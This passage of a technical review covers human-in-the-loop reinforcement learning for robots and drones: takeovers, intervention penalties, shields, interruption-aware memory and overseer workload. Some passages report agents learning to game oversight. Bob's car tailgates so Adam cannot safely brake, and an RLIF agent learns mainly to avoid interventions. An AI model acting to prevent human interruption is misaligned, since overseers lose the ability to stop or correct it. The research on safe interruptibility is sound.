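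2. The program trains both the actor and the critic on these recordings before the agent acts.
3. The agent starts to act, and its own steps go into a second buffer.
4. Each training batch contains 25 percent human steps and 75 percent agent steps.

The same combined loss applies before and after the agent starts to act. For the actor, its main terms are:

½(π(s) − a_H)² − Q(s, π(s))

Here π(s) is the actor's action and a_H is the human's. The critic minimises its one-step temporal-difference error, and a small penalty discourages large weights in both networks. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) gave the cloning, actor and critic terms equal weight and used 20,000 steps of pre-training.

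The factor of ½ makes this a fairly weak anchor. It corresponds to λ = ½ in the drift formula, so the actor would drift by the full slope k.

The main test used a simulated lunar lander and 20 human recordings. The table gives the average reward over all of training, with the standard error across three random seeds. DAPG is an earlier method that combines cloning with on-policy learning.

| Method | Average reward |
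|---|---|
| Full Cycle-of-Learning | 261.8 ± 22.5 |
| Without pre-training | 253.2 ± 46.5 |
| With prioritised replay instead of fixed shares | 245.2 ± 37.7 |
| DDPG from scratch | 153.0 ± 69.5 |
| DAPG | 128.0 ± 37.3 |
| Behaviour cloning alone | −48.8 ± 27.7 |
| Behaviour cloning, then DDPG | −57.4 ± 50.1 |
| Without the cloning loss | −105.7 ± 196.9 |

DDPG did much better from scratch than after cloning a human's example, at least when the critic was untrained and nothing kept the actor close to the cloned policy. The full method differed from cloning followed by DDPG in its pre-training, loss and batches, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference.

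Removing only the cloning loss is more informative. The agent did about as well as the full method for the first few hundred thousand steps, then deteriorated and collapsed suddenly several times. Since it had started well, the human data seems to steady training throughout, not just provide a starting point. But the three runs varied enormously, and the gap of 367 between this version and the full method is less than twice its standard error, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

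Pre-training made almost no difference to average performance over 5 million steps, but without it the agent began far below the cloned policy and needed several hundred thousand steps to catch up. Such early mistakes matter most when the agent is a real aircraft.

Goecks and colleagues also tested a version of the lander that received its whole reward at the end of each episode. Prioritised replay had worked about as well as fixed shares before, but here it broke down after about 1.3 million steps. They suggest that the fixed share kept the agent grounded in the human's behaviour. Prioritised replay would presumably have drawn the human steps less often as the critic learned to predict them well.

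### Landing a simulated drone

The other test was landing a quadrotor on a pad in gusty wind. The agent received 15 measurements, including the position and size of the pad in a downward-facing camera image, and controlled the drone with four velocity commands. Gusts lasted one to three seconds and could change a command by up to half its maximum. The reward came only at the end and depended on the distance r from the centre of the pad:

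1/(1 + r²)

A successful landing scored about 0.64, which corresponds to a distance of 0.75. With five human recordings, Cycle-of-Learning started above the other methods and improved steadily. DAPG reached a similar level by the end, while DDPG almost never landed successfully.

This evidence is encouraging for drones but limited. Goecks and colleagues removed parts of the method only in the lander task, so the results don't show which parts the drone task needed. They kept the share of human data at 25 percent except when testing prioritised replay. The method allows a person to intervene and add corrections to the human buffer, but the reported comparisons used demonstrations collected beforehand. The drone's reward measured how close it landed, with no separate penalty for a crash.

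### Penalising the actor when the critic is wrong

Parisi and colleagues try to steady the interaction between the two networks directly. The critic's temporal-difference error, δ, shows how far its estimates are from agreeing with each other and with the rewards. Their method, TD-regularisation, subtracts the squared error from the actor's objective:

Q(s, a) − ηδ²

Suppose the critic rates a sharp turn at 8 with an error of 3 and a gentle turn at 7 with an error of 0.5. An ordinary actor favours the sharp turn. Subtracting a penalty of η times the squared error, with η = 0.2, changes the scores to 8 − 1.8 = 6.2 and 7 − 0.05 = 6.95, so the actor favours the gentle turn. As the critic improves, the penalty shrinks and restricts the actor less. An older method updates the actor only when the critic is accurate enough, which can make training very slow.

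With this penalty, every run in the two-parameter example reached the best policy. The method also works alongside other remedies, such as twin critics. Parisi and colleagues tested it on standard benchmarks, without human data.

The penalty could cause trouble in two ways when a human is involved. Calculating δ requires a reward and a next state, so the penalty can't directly detect an error about an action that nobody has carried out. It also penalises randomness, even when the critic is right. If a gust makes an action worth either 8 or 2 with equal probability, a critic that correctly predicts the average, 5, is still off by 3 every time. Inconsistent corrections would have a similar effect, and the actor might learn to avoid situations where people often intervene.

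### Restraining the critic's estimates

The most common remedy for overrated actions is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. In the example with ten worthless actions, this cuts the average highest score from 1.5 to about 0.7 if the two critics' errors are independent. In practice both critics learn from the same data, so the benefit is probably smaller. Many robot systems also use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network and so limits how extreme its estimates can become for unfamiliar actions.

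These remedies don't address every cause of instability. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, HIL-SERL used twin critics, layer normalisation and batches drawn equally from its two buffers, but its critic still overestimated the value of the bad steps before a rescue. Taking the lower of two estimates can't remove an overestimate that both critics have learned.

*ReF-HIL* restrains the critic more directly. It learns which actions are close to those a human would take in each state, and chooses one of them as a reference action. Outside this region, it discards the critic's own estimate and uses:

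value of the reference action − (c + squared distance from the reference action)

Here c is a small constant. If the reference action is worth 0.6, c is 0.05 and the agent's action is 0.5 away, the estimate is 0.6 − 0.05 − 0.25 = 0.3, even if the network would have output 5. An action outside the region can therefore never get a higher estimate than the reference action, and the slope of the estimate moves the actor back towards the reference.

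The method also sets a lower bound on the critic's estimates for the human's successful behaviour, because a new critic can underestimate as well as overestimate. After about five minutes of training on the cable task, the estimates of a critic without this bound were off by 0.65 on average along a successful run, compared with 0.14 for the full method. If the human marks a state as unrecoverable, the method trains both of its value estimators to predict that no success will follow.

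Across five real tasks, the full method succeeded 91.7 to 100 percent of the time, while HIL-SERL never exceeded 16.7 percent with the same 20 demonstrations per task. On the cable task, success fell from 95 to 47 percent without the value guidance, and by 18 points without the limit on actions far from the human's. But that limit can also exclude actions better than the human's. Without it, a robot fitting gears succeeded every time and finished in about half as many steps.

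In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) train the critic on the actual return of each recorded episode instead of bootstrapping. They argue that bootstrapped targets make poor use of corrections because they value each human action by assuming that the agent's weaker policy acts next. Their actor compares its own action with the recorded one and imitates whichever the critic rates higher. It never searches untried actions for the highest estimate, and it stops imitating the human action once its own is better.

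On a real USB plug insertion task, this method reached 99 percent success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100 percent. Wang and Wang have not yet reported tests that separate the critic's effect from the actor's.

*ReF-HIL* points out that even with recorded returns, a human rescue can raise the value assigned to the mistake that preceded it. Returns from whole episodes also vary more than one-step targets do.

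### Modelling the spread of returns

Zhang and colleagues designed GAINS for people who intervene at inconsistent times. An ordinary critic predicts the average return, which hides the difference between a safe action and a risky one. GAINS's two critics instead each predict 25 points across the distribution of returns, from worst to best.

Suppose a sharp turn returns −1, −1, 9 or 9 with equal probability, and a gentle turn returns 3, 3, 4 or 4. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so an ordinary critic favours the sharp turn. The lower halves of the returns average −1 and 3, which favours the gentle turn.

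When GAINS calculates a training target, it discards the two highest of these 50 predictions, which reduces overestimation. When the agent acts, it samples several actions from its policy and carries out the one with the best average over the lowest 50 or 70 percent of the distribution, depending on the task. The actor's training still uses average returns.

The reward is 10 for success and −1 for a safety violation or for the step just before an intervention. Critics of this type usually limit the influence of any error above 1, which would also weaken the signal from a rare success. GAINS therefore raises the threshold to 10.

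In a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94 percent of the time, 44 percentage points more than RLIF and 67 more than HIL-SERL. When the agent sampled its actions in the ordinary way, success fell by 13 points and training averaged 28 more safety violations. Restoring the usual error threshold reduced success by 31 points but also reduced violations, because the agent became too cautious to make much progress.

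RLIF also received the success reward in this comparison. In a separate test with only its original intervention penalty, it did about as well for the first 3,000 steps and then deteriorated quickly, because it had mainly learned to avoid interventions.

The simulated results may overstate how well GAINS works, because people decided when to intervene but a trained program supplied the corrective actions. For the box task, the researchers had trained that program with GAINS itself, using a more detailed reward. In tests on two real robots, people also supplied the actions. After 35 to 60 minutes, GAINS had a success rate above 90 percent at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug.

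### Which remedies have met real corrections

A remedy that keeps training stable with recorded demonstrations may not do so with a person who reacts to the agent as it learns. The table lists the kind of human input used with each remedy in the experiments above.

| Remedy | Human input in the tests |
|---|---|
| Combined loss with 25 percent human data | Recorded demonstrations, in simulation |
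| TD-regularisation | None |
| Critic warm-up | Mostly recorded data, including some corrections |
| Twin critics, normalisation and equal batches | Live corrections on real robots |
| Credit correction (PACT) | Live corrections on real robots |
| Anchors that vary with human consistency | Live corrections on real robots |
| Limits on values far from human actions | Live corrections on real robots |
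| Recorded returns instead of bootstrapping | Live corrections on a real robot |
| Modelling the spread of returns | Live corrections on real robots, timing only in simulation |

The real-robot tests mostly measured success and human effort on object-handling tasks. They give little evidence about rare catastrophic actions, which a more stable critic could still misjudge.

Scripted overseers are a weak substitute for live ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that common assumptions used to simulate humans don't match how people intervene. They built a scripted overseer that responds to the robot's progress, and testing algorithms with it produced a ranking closer to the one from real users.

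Their own method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to the value of steps taken during interventions, which guides exploration towards the human's corrections. Success was 10 to 50 percent higher than with competing methods, in simulation and on real robots. This optimism about the human's actions is compatible with the pessimism of GAINS, which applies to actions the agent might take next.

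## Correcting a single drone in training and in flight

A small drone has to keep flying, so it can't stop and wait for help as a robot arm can. One crash may destroy it, and its overseer often has only about a second to react. If the drone follows its own commands while a pilot shows it what to do, the pilot also has to choose each command without feeling its effect.

### Commands that the drone does not carry out

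In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues trained a 420-gram quadrotor to fly through a forest using a single camera. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed while a learned controller moved it left or right around the trees. A pilot first demonstrated the task. The researchers then used DAgger, so the drone flew itself while the pilot indicated the right commands with a joystick. The program recorded these commands but did not carry them out.

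Pilots tended to turn too far because the drone did not respond to their commands, and a controller that copied them could quickly get worse. The researchers therefore added a line to the video showing roughly where each command would have taken the drone. Pilots also reacted late when the drone turned unexpectedly, so the researchers let them label recordings at a third of normal speed.

During flights, the pilot could take over or force an emergency landing, because labelling a recording can't prevent a crash. So the drone collected no data from the situations it would have reached without these interventions. According to Ross and colleagues, DAgger's guarantee still holds if the drone can learn a policy that stays within the region the pilot considers safe.

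After three rounds of training, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures in a park and 40 metres in dense forest. The pilot managed over 220 metres in the park and about 80 in the forest. Many of the drone's failures involved branches and leaves, which were hard to see, or trees outside the camera's view. Typically, the drone swerved around one tree, lost sight of it, and hit it while avoiding the next. Ross and colleagues suggested giving the drone a wider view or some memory of what it had recently seen.

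### Takeovers in an orchard

Wei, Ragbir and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards*, let the pilot take control instead, as in HG-DAgger. Their drone flew between rows of fruit and nut trees at a constant height and 0.6 m/s, slowly enough for the pilot to react. The pilot could correct only its heading, because a pilot with full control might avoid the trees by flying above them or slowing down sharply, and such varied examples made training inconsistent.

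The first demonstrations supplied 23,557 steps of human steering. The next three rounds added 5,193, 2,507 and 630 steps, as the drone needed less and less help. After three rounds, the average intervention rate was below 10 percent.

Wei and colleagues stopped there because the pilot's corrections were becoming less useful. As the drone improved, the pilot found it harder to tell whether it was about to crash and tended to wait until the last moment to correct it. Retraining on these late corrections could make the drone worse.

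They also tested the drone at up to 1 m/s, but no faster, because the pilot would not have had time to rescue it. At higher speeds, the corrections have to come from a program, such as the safety filter in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning

The forest and orchard drones only copied their pilots. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, combined takeovers with a reward. They treat the overseer and the agent as a single mixed policy:

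π_mix(a | s) = G(s)·π_ref(a | s) + (1 − G(s))·π(a | s)

G(s) is the probability that the overseer intervenes in state s, π_ref is the overseer's policy and π is the agent's. Suppose the overseer intervenes 80 percent of the time near a wall, always by turning left, while the agent on its own turns left 10 percent of the time. The drone then turns left with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The agent receives a penalty of b = 5 on every step that the overseer controls. The ordinary reward is at most 7 per step, for flying straight towards the goal at 0.2 m/s, so a step under the overseer's control earns at most 2. With a discount factor of 0.96, a takeover that starts in five steps and lasts for ten lowers the return by about 34.

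**The masked gradient.** When the data come from the mixed policy, the correct on-policy update includes an extra factor:

K = (1 − G(s))·π(a | s)/π_mix(a | s)

K is the probability that the agent, and not the overseer, chose the executed action. For the left turn, K is 0.02/0.82, or about 0.024, so the agent should get almost no credit for it. The algorithm can't calculate K because G and π_ref are unknown, so it sets K to 1 on steps where the agent was in control and 0 on steps where the overseer was. Wang and colleagues warn that this may be inaccurate in states where the overseer intervenes only some of the time, but they found the errors acceptable.

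The actor's policy gradient therefore excludes the overseer's steps, which avoids the abrupt changes that on-policy training can make after a takeover. The critic still learns from every step and passes the penalties back to earlier states, so the actor learns to avoid situations that lead to a takeover.

**The imitation term.** With the mask alone, the agent learns nothing about how to act once it is in trouble, because the overseer is always in control by then. The full method therefore copies the overseer on those steps. Training minimises:

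−Σ advantage × log π(a | s) + α·Σ (μ(s) − a_ref)²

The first sum covers the agent's steps and the second covers the overseer's. Here μ(s) is the average action of the agent's policy, a_ref is the overseer's action, and α is 2.

### Simulated flights and the discarded crashes

Wang and colleagues first tested the method in a simulated area 10 metres square, with walls and buckets as obstacles. They used 90 layouts for training and 10 for testing. The policy controlled the drone's tilt based on depth images, distance sensors, the drone's velocity and the direction of the goal. It included an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next, which gave it a memory of the last 2.5 seconds.

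A scripted overseer stood in for the human. It planned routes using a complete map that the agent couldn't see. To decide when to intervene, it used a classifier trained on 50,000 frames in which people had kept a partly trained drone safe.

The table shows how often each drone collided once the overseer was gone. The ordinary reinforcement learning agent used PPO and learned from its crashes.

| Training method | Test flights with a collision |
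|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 40% |
| DAgger | 24% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 22.5% |
| Intervention penalty and mask, no imitation | 42% |
| Intervention penalty, mask and imitation | 0% |

Without the imitation term, the drone performed acceptably while the overseer was present but crashed often when the overseer was absent. An intervention penalty therefore doesn't necessarily stop an agent from depending on its overseer. The agent also needs to learn what to do in situations where the overseer used to take over.

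The last five evaluations had no collisions, which is encouraging, but they all used the same ten layouts and included only about 50 flights in total. Even 50 independent flights without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6 percent.

The scripted overseer prevented only about 95 percent of collisions. Wang and colleagues discarded the episodes with the remaining collisions so that the agent would learn only from interventions. Their description of the drone as learning to avoid collisions without ever experiencing one is therefore true only of the training data. A real drone would have crashed in the discarded episodes. Discarding them could also leave a blind spot, because the agent gets no penalty in the situations that the overseer handles badly.

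The drone trained with interventions generally kept further from obstacles than the one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It also found its way out of a dead end where the other drone stopped. The reward may explain why the other drone stayed there, since hovering earned 5 points per step while backing out at 0.2 m/s earned nothing. The drone trained with DAgger also escaped. Both successful drones had learned from an overseer that planned with the full map.

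### Real flights with a human overseer

The real drone weighed 1.6 kg and flew among foam-board pillars. Wang and colleagues took the networks trained in simulation and fine-tuned the policy on 100,000 frames of human flying. A person then watched the drone and took over by remote control when necessary. Each round of training used 5,000 frames, or about 20 flights through the obstacles.

In two new layouts, the share of time under human control and the average length of human control both fell substantially as training went on. The share did not fall below 1 percent, although it had in simulation. The researchers attribute this to noisy depth images and a delay of up to 0.4 seconds between the drone's observations and actions.

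These results appear only as graphs. A human was ready to intervene in every test because Wang and colleagues considered it too dangerous to let the drone fly without one. The real flights therefore show that the drone needed less help, but not how often it would have crashed without any.

### Success with an overseer and without one

A drone's success with an overseer during training can be very different from its success without one. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through forests by imitation. A scripted overseer with full knowledge of each forest labelled the right action in every state the drone visited and took over when the drone was in danger. Lee measured success with the overseer during training and without it in new forests.

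| Policy | Success with the overseer | Success alone |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 73.6% | 0% |
| After one round of DAgger | 82.6% | 21.1% |
| After two rounds of DAgger | 94.0% | 12.8% |

After the second round, the drone succeeded more often with the overseer but less often alone. Someone who saw only the supervised flights would have thought the drone was almost ready. The two kinds of test used different forests, so the overseer may not account for the whole gap in success. But the policy controlled the drone for only about half to two thirds of the supervised flying time.

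Lee also found that the cloned policy failed because it had learned to repeat the last command sent to the drone, which was one of its inputs. On recordings of expert flight, replacing the last command with one from another moment changed the policy's output by 0.85 m/s, while replacing the camera image changed it by only 0.01 m/s. An expert's command is usually close to the previous one, so the policy looked nearly perfect on recorded data, but in flight nothing corrected the drone as it drifted off course.

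Human takeovers may make it harder to notice that a policy is just repeating the last command. Right after the overseer returns control, that command is the overseer's, so a policy that repeats it will briefly fly well.

Lee then added a shield that kept obstacles in memory for 15 seconds and changed commands that would bring the drone too close to them. With the shield, the policy from the first round succeeded on 52.2 percent of missions, and its crash rate fell from 72.2 to 22.2 percent. Some missions that would have ended in a crash timed out instead, and the timeout rate rose from 2.8 to 23.3 percent.

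### Demonstrations first, then interventions

A pilot with time for only 20 flights could demonstrate the task on all of them or spend some correcting the drone. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) compared these options on a simulated landing task. Its method was an early version of Cycle-of-Learning that used only behaviour cloning, without a reward.

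Four people each trained drones in three ways, using 4, 8, 12 or 20 flights. They gave only demonstrations, only interventions, or demonstrations for the first half of the flights and interventions for the second. To intervene, the person held a trigger and took control. The program retrained the policy in the background as new data arrived, so the person could soon see the effect of a correction.

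A landing counted as successful if the drone came down within half a metre of the pad's centre. The table gives the average success rate over 100 test landings, with the standard error across participants.

| Training flights | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations, then interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54.0% ± 9.0 | 74.8% ± 9.4 |
| 20 | 76.3% ± 2.7 | 90.3% ± 5.6 |

With 20 flights, the combination also used about 1,575 steps of human control, or two and a half minutes, 38 percent less than demonstrations alone. Averaged over all the comparisons, it used 32 percent less human data and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

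Training on interventions alone gave the worst results with 8, 12 and 20 flights. The policy started out random, so the drone first had to learn basic stable flight from scattered corrections. This supports giving some demonstrations before handing control to the policy.

Goecks and colleagues gave each method the same number of flights, which they describe as equal human time. A person who intervenes has to watch the whole flight even if they steer for only part of it, so a 32 percent reduction in data doesn't mean 32 percent less work. With only four participants, the size of the improvement is also uncertain, especially after eight flights.

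For comparison, the researchers trained a PPO agent that received a reward only for landing successfully. It failed to learn the full task in 1,000 flights. When the drone descended at a fixed rate and the agent controlled only its sideways and forward movement, the agent learned to land every time after about 500 flights.

### Changing the reward during obstacle avoidance

Sometimes a drone flies badly because its reward discourages the right manoeuvre. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *UAV Obstacle Avoidance by Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement in Arbitrary 3D Environment*, trained simulated drones with DDPG and TD3 to reach distant targets. To keep a drone from wandering, they penalised it whenever its heading was at least 15 degrees away from the target. The penalty for flying at 90 degrees to the target was 0.2 per step. A 20-step detour around a building would therefore be penalised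 by 4, half the reward of 8 for arriving.

Their solution was to change the reward while the drone avoids an obstacle:

1. A person looks at 2,000 short sequences, each five steps long, and marks whether the drone is in a situation that calls for avoidance.
2. A classifier learns to make the same judgement.
3. When the classifier detects such a situation during later training, the program removes the heading penalty. It uses the drone's distance sensors to pick a temporary target in a clear direction and rewards the drone for heading towards it.
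4. Once the obstacle is out of the way, the original reward returns.

The table shows the share of 100 test flights that reached the target. All of these drones used depth images.

| Environment | DDPG | DDPG with changing reward | TD3 | TD3 with changing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 73% | 92% | 85% | 94% |
| Countryside | 57% | 65% | 51% | 62% |
| Forest | 75% | 81% | 80% | 85% |

The drones with the changing reward succeeded more often in every comparison, although a difference of 5 or 6 points over 100 flights could be due to chance. They also received the classifier's judgement as an extra input, so part of the improvement may have come from knowing that an obstacle required a detour.

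In the method of Li and colleagues, a person labels data before the final training begins but can't block any action, which is a much smaller role than an overseer's. The method makes the right manoeuvre easier to learn but doesn't protect the drone while it learns.

### How a takeover affects a drone's memory

A drone often needs memory, because obstacles leave its camera's view and information about other aircraft arrives late. Memory also makes it harder for an overseer to hand back control. While the overseer steers, the policy keeps updating its memory with observations from the overseer's flight path, so it resumes control with a different memory from the one it would have had without the intervention.

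Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied this in a simple two-dimensional simulation. They described the takeovers with a version of Langlois and Everitt's modified-action process for agents that see only part of the state. A drone flying at 1.5 m/s had to reach its destination while avoiding ten other aircraft, of which it could track at most three at a time. It received the direction of its destination for only half a second, followed by four seconds without it. An agent without memory succeeded only about 10 percent of the time, even with three other aircraft instead of ten.

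The researchers trained the drone's LSTM policy with PPO, including takeovers in some training episodes. They then studied what happened when scripted overseers took control of the finished policy.

Each test paired two flights with the same starting conditions and random seed. The policy controlled all of one flight, while an overseer took over for one or two seconds during the other. Conrad and colleagues counted the pairs in which only the interrupted drone collided after the overseer returned control. They also counted the pairs in which only the uninterrupted drone completed its mission, which they call lost successes.

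With the standard policy, 15 percent of pairs had a collision after handback that the uninterrupted flight avoided, and in 23 percent the uninterrupted flight succeeded but the interrupted one failed. These figures leave out pairs in which the interruption turned a failure into a success, so they don't give the net effect of a takeover. The researchers also excluded collisions in the first 1.5 seconds after handback, because the overseer might have caused them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the most immediate dangers of handback.

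A takeover changes both the drone's position and the policy's memory. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers repeated the uninterrupted flight up to the moment when handback would have occurred, then replaced the policy's memory with the one from the interrupted flight, leaving the drone's position and current observation unchanged. This alone raised the rate of later collisions by 4.6 percent, so the altered memory caused some of the harm.

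The effects can persist because an altered memory leads to different commands, which take the drone to different places. What it observes there changes its memory further. When Conrad and colleagues gave both policies identical observations after handback, their memories became more alike much faster than in actual flights.

**Length of the takeover.** In another test, one 20-step takeover caused a lost success in 48 percent of pairs, while four 5-step takeovers did so in about 30 percent. Three 10-step takeovers did so in about 35 percent, even though the overseer was in control for 30 steps in total. The short breaks between takeovers apparently let the policy recover.

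Clearing the policy's memory when the human handed back control made collisions more common, because it also erased useful information about the other aircraft and the destination. Freezing or hiding the policy's observations during a takeover did not reliably help either.

### Telling the policy that someone else was flying

Conrad and colleagues then designed three policies that receive two extra inputs, a signal showing whether an overseer replaced the last action and the action that the policy had proposed. They differ in how this information reaches the memory:

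- The **dual-feature** design processes the extra inputs separately from the ordinary observations, then feeds both into one memory.
- The **dual-memory** design keeps one memory for the environment and another for interruptions, and combines them only when choosing an action.
- The **gated** design uses the extra inputs to strengthen, weaken or shift parts of the observation before they enter the memory.

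In the scheduled takeovers, the best design reduced both collisions after handback (by 74 percent) and lost successes (by 69 percent). When nobody interrupted, none of the three designs did worse than the standard policy.

The table shows the percentage of pairs with a lost success under different kinds of takeover. In the second row, an overseer was more likely to take over the closer another aircraft came.

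| Takeover | Standard policy | Three new designs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled in advance | 23% | 7–14% |
| Triggered by nearby aircraft | 47% | 24–38% |
| Human operator | 65% | 21–25% |

When an overseer always took over at a fixed distance from another aircraft, the dual-feature design lost a success in about 24 percent of pairs and the gated design in 29 percent. The dual-memory design lost one in 47 percent, little better than the standard policy. Keeping the two memories separate may be a disadvantage, because information about the takeover then can't change how the policy stores what it observes.

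All the policies encountered takeovers during training, so experience of being interrupted can't explain the improvement. But because the standard policy did not receive the two extra inputs, the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from those inputs and how much from the new designs. The human test involved one operator and 40 interrupted flights per design. Conrad and colleagues call for more realistic simulations and further training runs.

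### What this means for training with takeovers

These experiments tested takeovers after training, when the policy was no longer learning, but the same problem could arise while a human trains a drone. If the drone makes a mistake shortly after the human returns control, the takeover may have contributed to it. The human then has to intervene again, and an intervention penalty would treat the policy as solely responsible for the mistake.

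Conrad and colleagues' training method suggests how to handle this. Like Wang and colleagues, they leave the overseer's steps out of the actor's policy gradient but let the critic learn from them. They also keep those steps in the sequence used to train the memory, so the policy can learn what happens to its observations during and after a takeover. A program that stores human and agent steps in separate buffers would have to preserve their order to do the same.

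Training also needs takeovers of different lengths. Conrad and colleagues used takeovers that started at random times and lasted 5 to 20 steps, and they gradually raised the share of episodes with a takeover from zero to half. This let the policy learn basic navigation before it had to handle interruptions.

A shorter memory might be another option. The drone in Wang and colleagues' experiments rebuilt its memory from the last 2.5 seconds of observations, so any direct trace of a takeover disappeared 2.5 seconds after the human returned control. But the drone in Conrad and colleagues' task went four seconds at a time without information about its destination, so with a memory that short it would have lost track of where it was going.

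## Correcting many agents at once

An overseer who can keep one drone safe may not be able to protect a team. Two drones can each choose a safe action and still collide. Correcting one drone also changes what the others experience and therefore learn. While the overseer is helping one drone, another may get into danger unnoticed.

### Actions that are dangerous only in combination

Suppose two drones approach a narrow gap from opposite sides. Either can fly through if the other waits, but they collide if both continue. A blocker that receives only one drone's position and proposed action can't distinguish these cases, because its input is the same in both.

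Correcting one drone's action requires knowing what the other drones are doing, and the number of joint actions (combinations of one action per drone) grows quickly as drones are added. If each drone has five possible actions, two drones have 25 joint actions and ten have almost 10 million. A person would probably look for pairs of drones that are too close together, but ten drones form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225.

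The overseer also needs more warning. Suppose two drones fly toward each other at 10 m/s, each can brake at 5 m/s², and the overseer takes one second to react. If the overseer can brake both at once, the drones must be at least 40 m apart when the overseer starts to react. If the overseer brakes one and needs another second to brake the other, they must be at least 50 m apart. A single drone approaching a wall needs only 20 m.

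If the overseer always stops the same one of two drones, that drone learns from the intervention penalty to give way. The other learns that it can keep going, because the overseer always clears its path.

A shield can check the joint action automatically. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) uses several shields, each responsible for part of the environment and the agents in it. In one example, one agent proposes to stay and the other to join, and the shield makes both stay because the combination is unsafe. Any agent whose action the shield changes also receives a fixed penalty. The paper proves that every executed joint action is safe, but as with any shield, the guarantee depends on the model used to build it.

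According to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), one earlier method makes only some of the agents switch to a backup policy. Some shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they can't guarantee safety beyond those steps. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a later paper on shields for teams.

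### Learning from another agent's interruptions

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam's car is in front, and Bob's car can't overtake it. Each car gets a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for driving too close to the vehicle ahead.

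Adam often takes control of his car and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to prevent these interruptions by following too closely, even though nobody ever interrupted Bob's car itself, because the extra speed outweighs the small penalty for doing so. If Adam later needs to brake because of snow, he can't do so safely.

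This problem remains even if each car has a safely interruptible algorithm, which learns as if nobody will interrupt it again. The algorithm ignores interruptions to its own car, but Bob's car still encounters Adam's braking as part of the traffic.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define a version of the property for several agents, with two conditions:

- The agents must keep trying every action in every state, despite the interruptions.
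- Given the current state, actions and Q-values, the next update must not depend on how likely interruptions are to take effect.

Unlike the single-agent definition, this one doesn't require the agents to learn the best policy. The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and agents that learn together may never settle on a stable set of policies.

Whether agents meet the second condition depends on what they observe. Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. B currently prefers 1 but explores with probability ε, so it chooses 0 with probability ε/2. An interruption forces B to choose 1 with probability θ. When A chooses 0, its chance of a reward is:

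(ε/2)(1 − θ)

With ε = 0.2, this is 10 percent without interruptions and 1 percent with θ = 0.9. An independent learner records only its own action, so B's interruptions lower its estimate for action 0. A joint-action learner records both actions, so it learns that two zeros earn 1 and that a 0 and a 1 earn nothing, no matter how often B is interrupted.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners using Q-learning meet both conditions if they explore enough, whereas independent Q-learners don't. But joint-action learners need an estimate for every combination of actions, which quickly becomes impractical as the team grows.

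**Discarding interrupted steps.** Independent learners can meet the conditions if every agent receives a signal when any agent is interrupted and discards that step. In the example, A's chance of a reward in the remaining data is again 10 percent. Discarding steps can waste a lot of data. If each drone is under human control on 5 percent of steps, independently of the others, ten drones keep 60 percent of their steps and fifty keep only 8 percent.

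The proof also assumes that the decision to interrupt comes before the agents choose their actions. But an overseer who vetoes dangerous actions decides after seeing the proposed action. If the overseer stopped B only when it proposed 0, every step left after discarding the interrupted ones would show B choosing 1. A would then learn that choosing 0 never earns anything. Similarly, drones that discard every step on which the overseer stopped a teammate from swerving will learn as though teammates never swerve.

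As with a single agent, some interruptions fail in the proofs so that the agents can keep exploring. In one schedule for m agents, an interruption fails with probability c/n^(1/m) after n visits to a state, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, five agents and 100,000 visits, one interruption in ten still fails. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the schedule for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect that failures could decline faster in practice.

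The proofs cover agents that store their values in tables. A neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest drawing more training data from periods long after the last interruption, but did not test this.

### How many drones one person can correct

Even one agent can be demanding to oversee. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) points out that the overseer often has to watch throughout training, predict where the agent is heading and intervene immediately.

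Suppose each drone in a team needs a 6-second correction every 2 minutes. One drone takes up 5 percent of an operator's time, so ten drones would take up half of it. That sounds manageable, but the drones don't take turns. If they need help at random times and can't wait, the share of calls that find the operator busy is:

a/(1 + a)

Here a is the total time needed for corrections, as a fraction of one operator's time. For ten drones, a is 0.5, so a third of the calls come while the operator is busy. The operator misses about 100 calls an hour, despite being idle two thirds of the time.

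| Drones | Operator time needed | Calls missed by one operator | Calls missed by two operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 50 | 250% | 71% | 47% |

If the ten drones can wait in a queue, the average wait is 3 seconds, during which a drone flying at 10 m/s covers 30 m. The calculation also assumes that the operator notices every call and switches between drones instantly. Dangers that involve several drones make matters worse, because two drones on a collision course may need help at the same moment.

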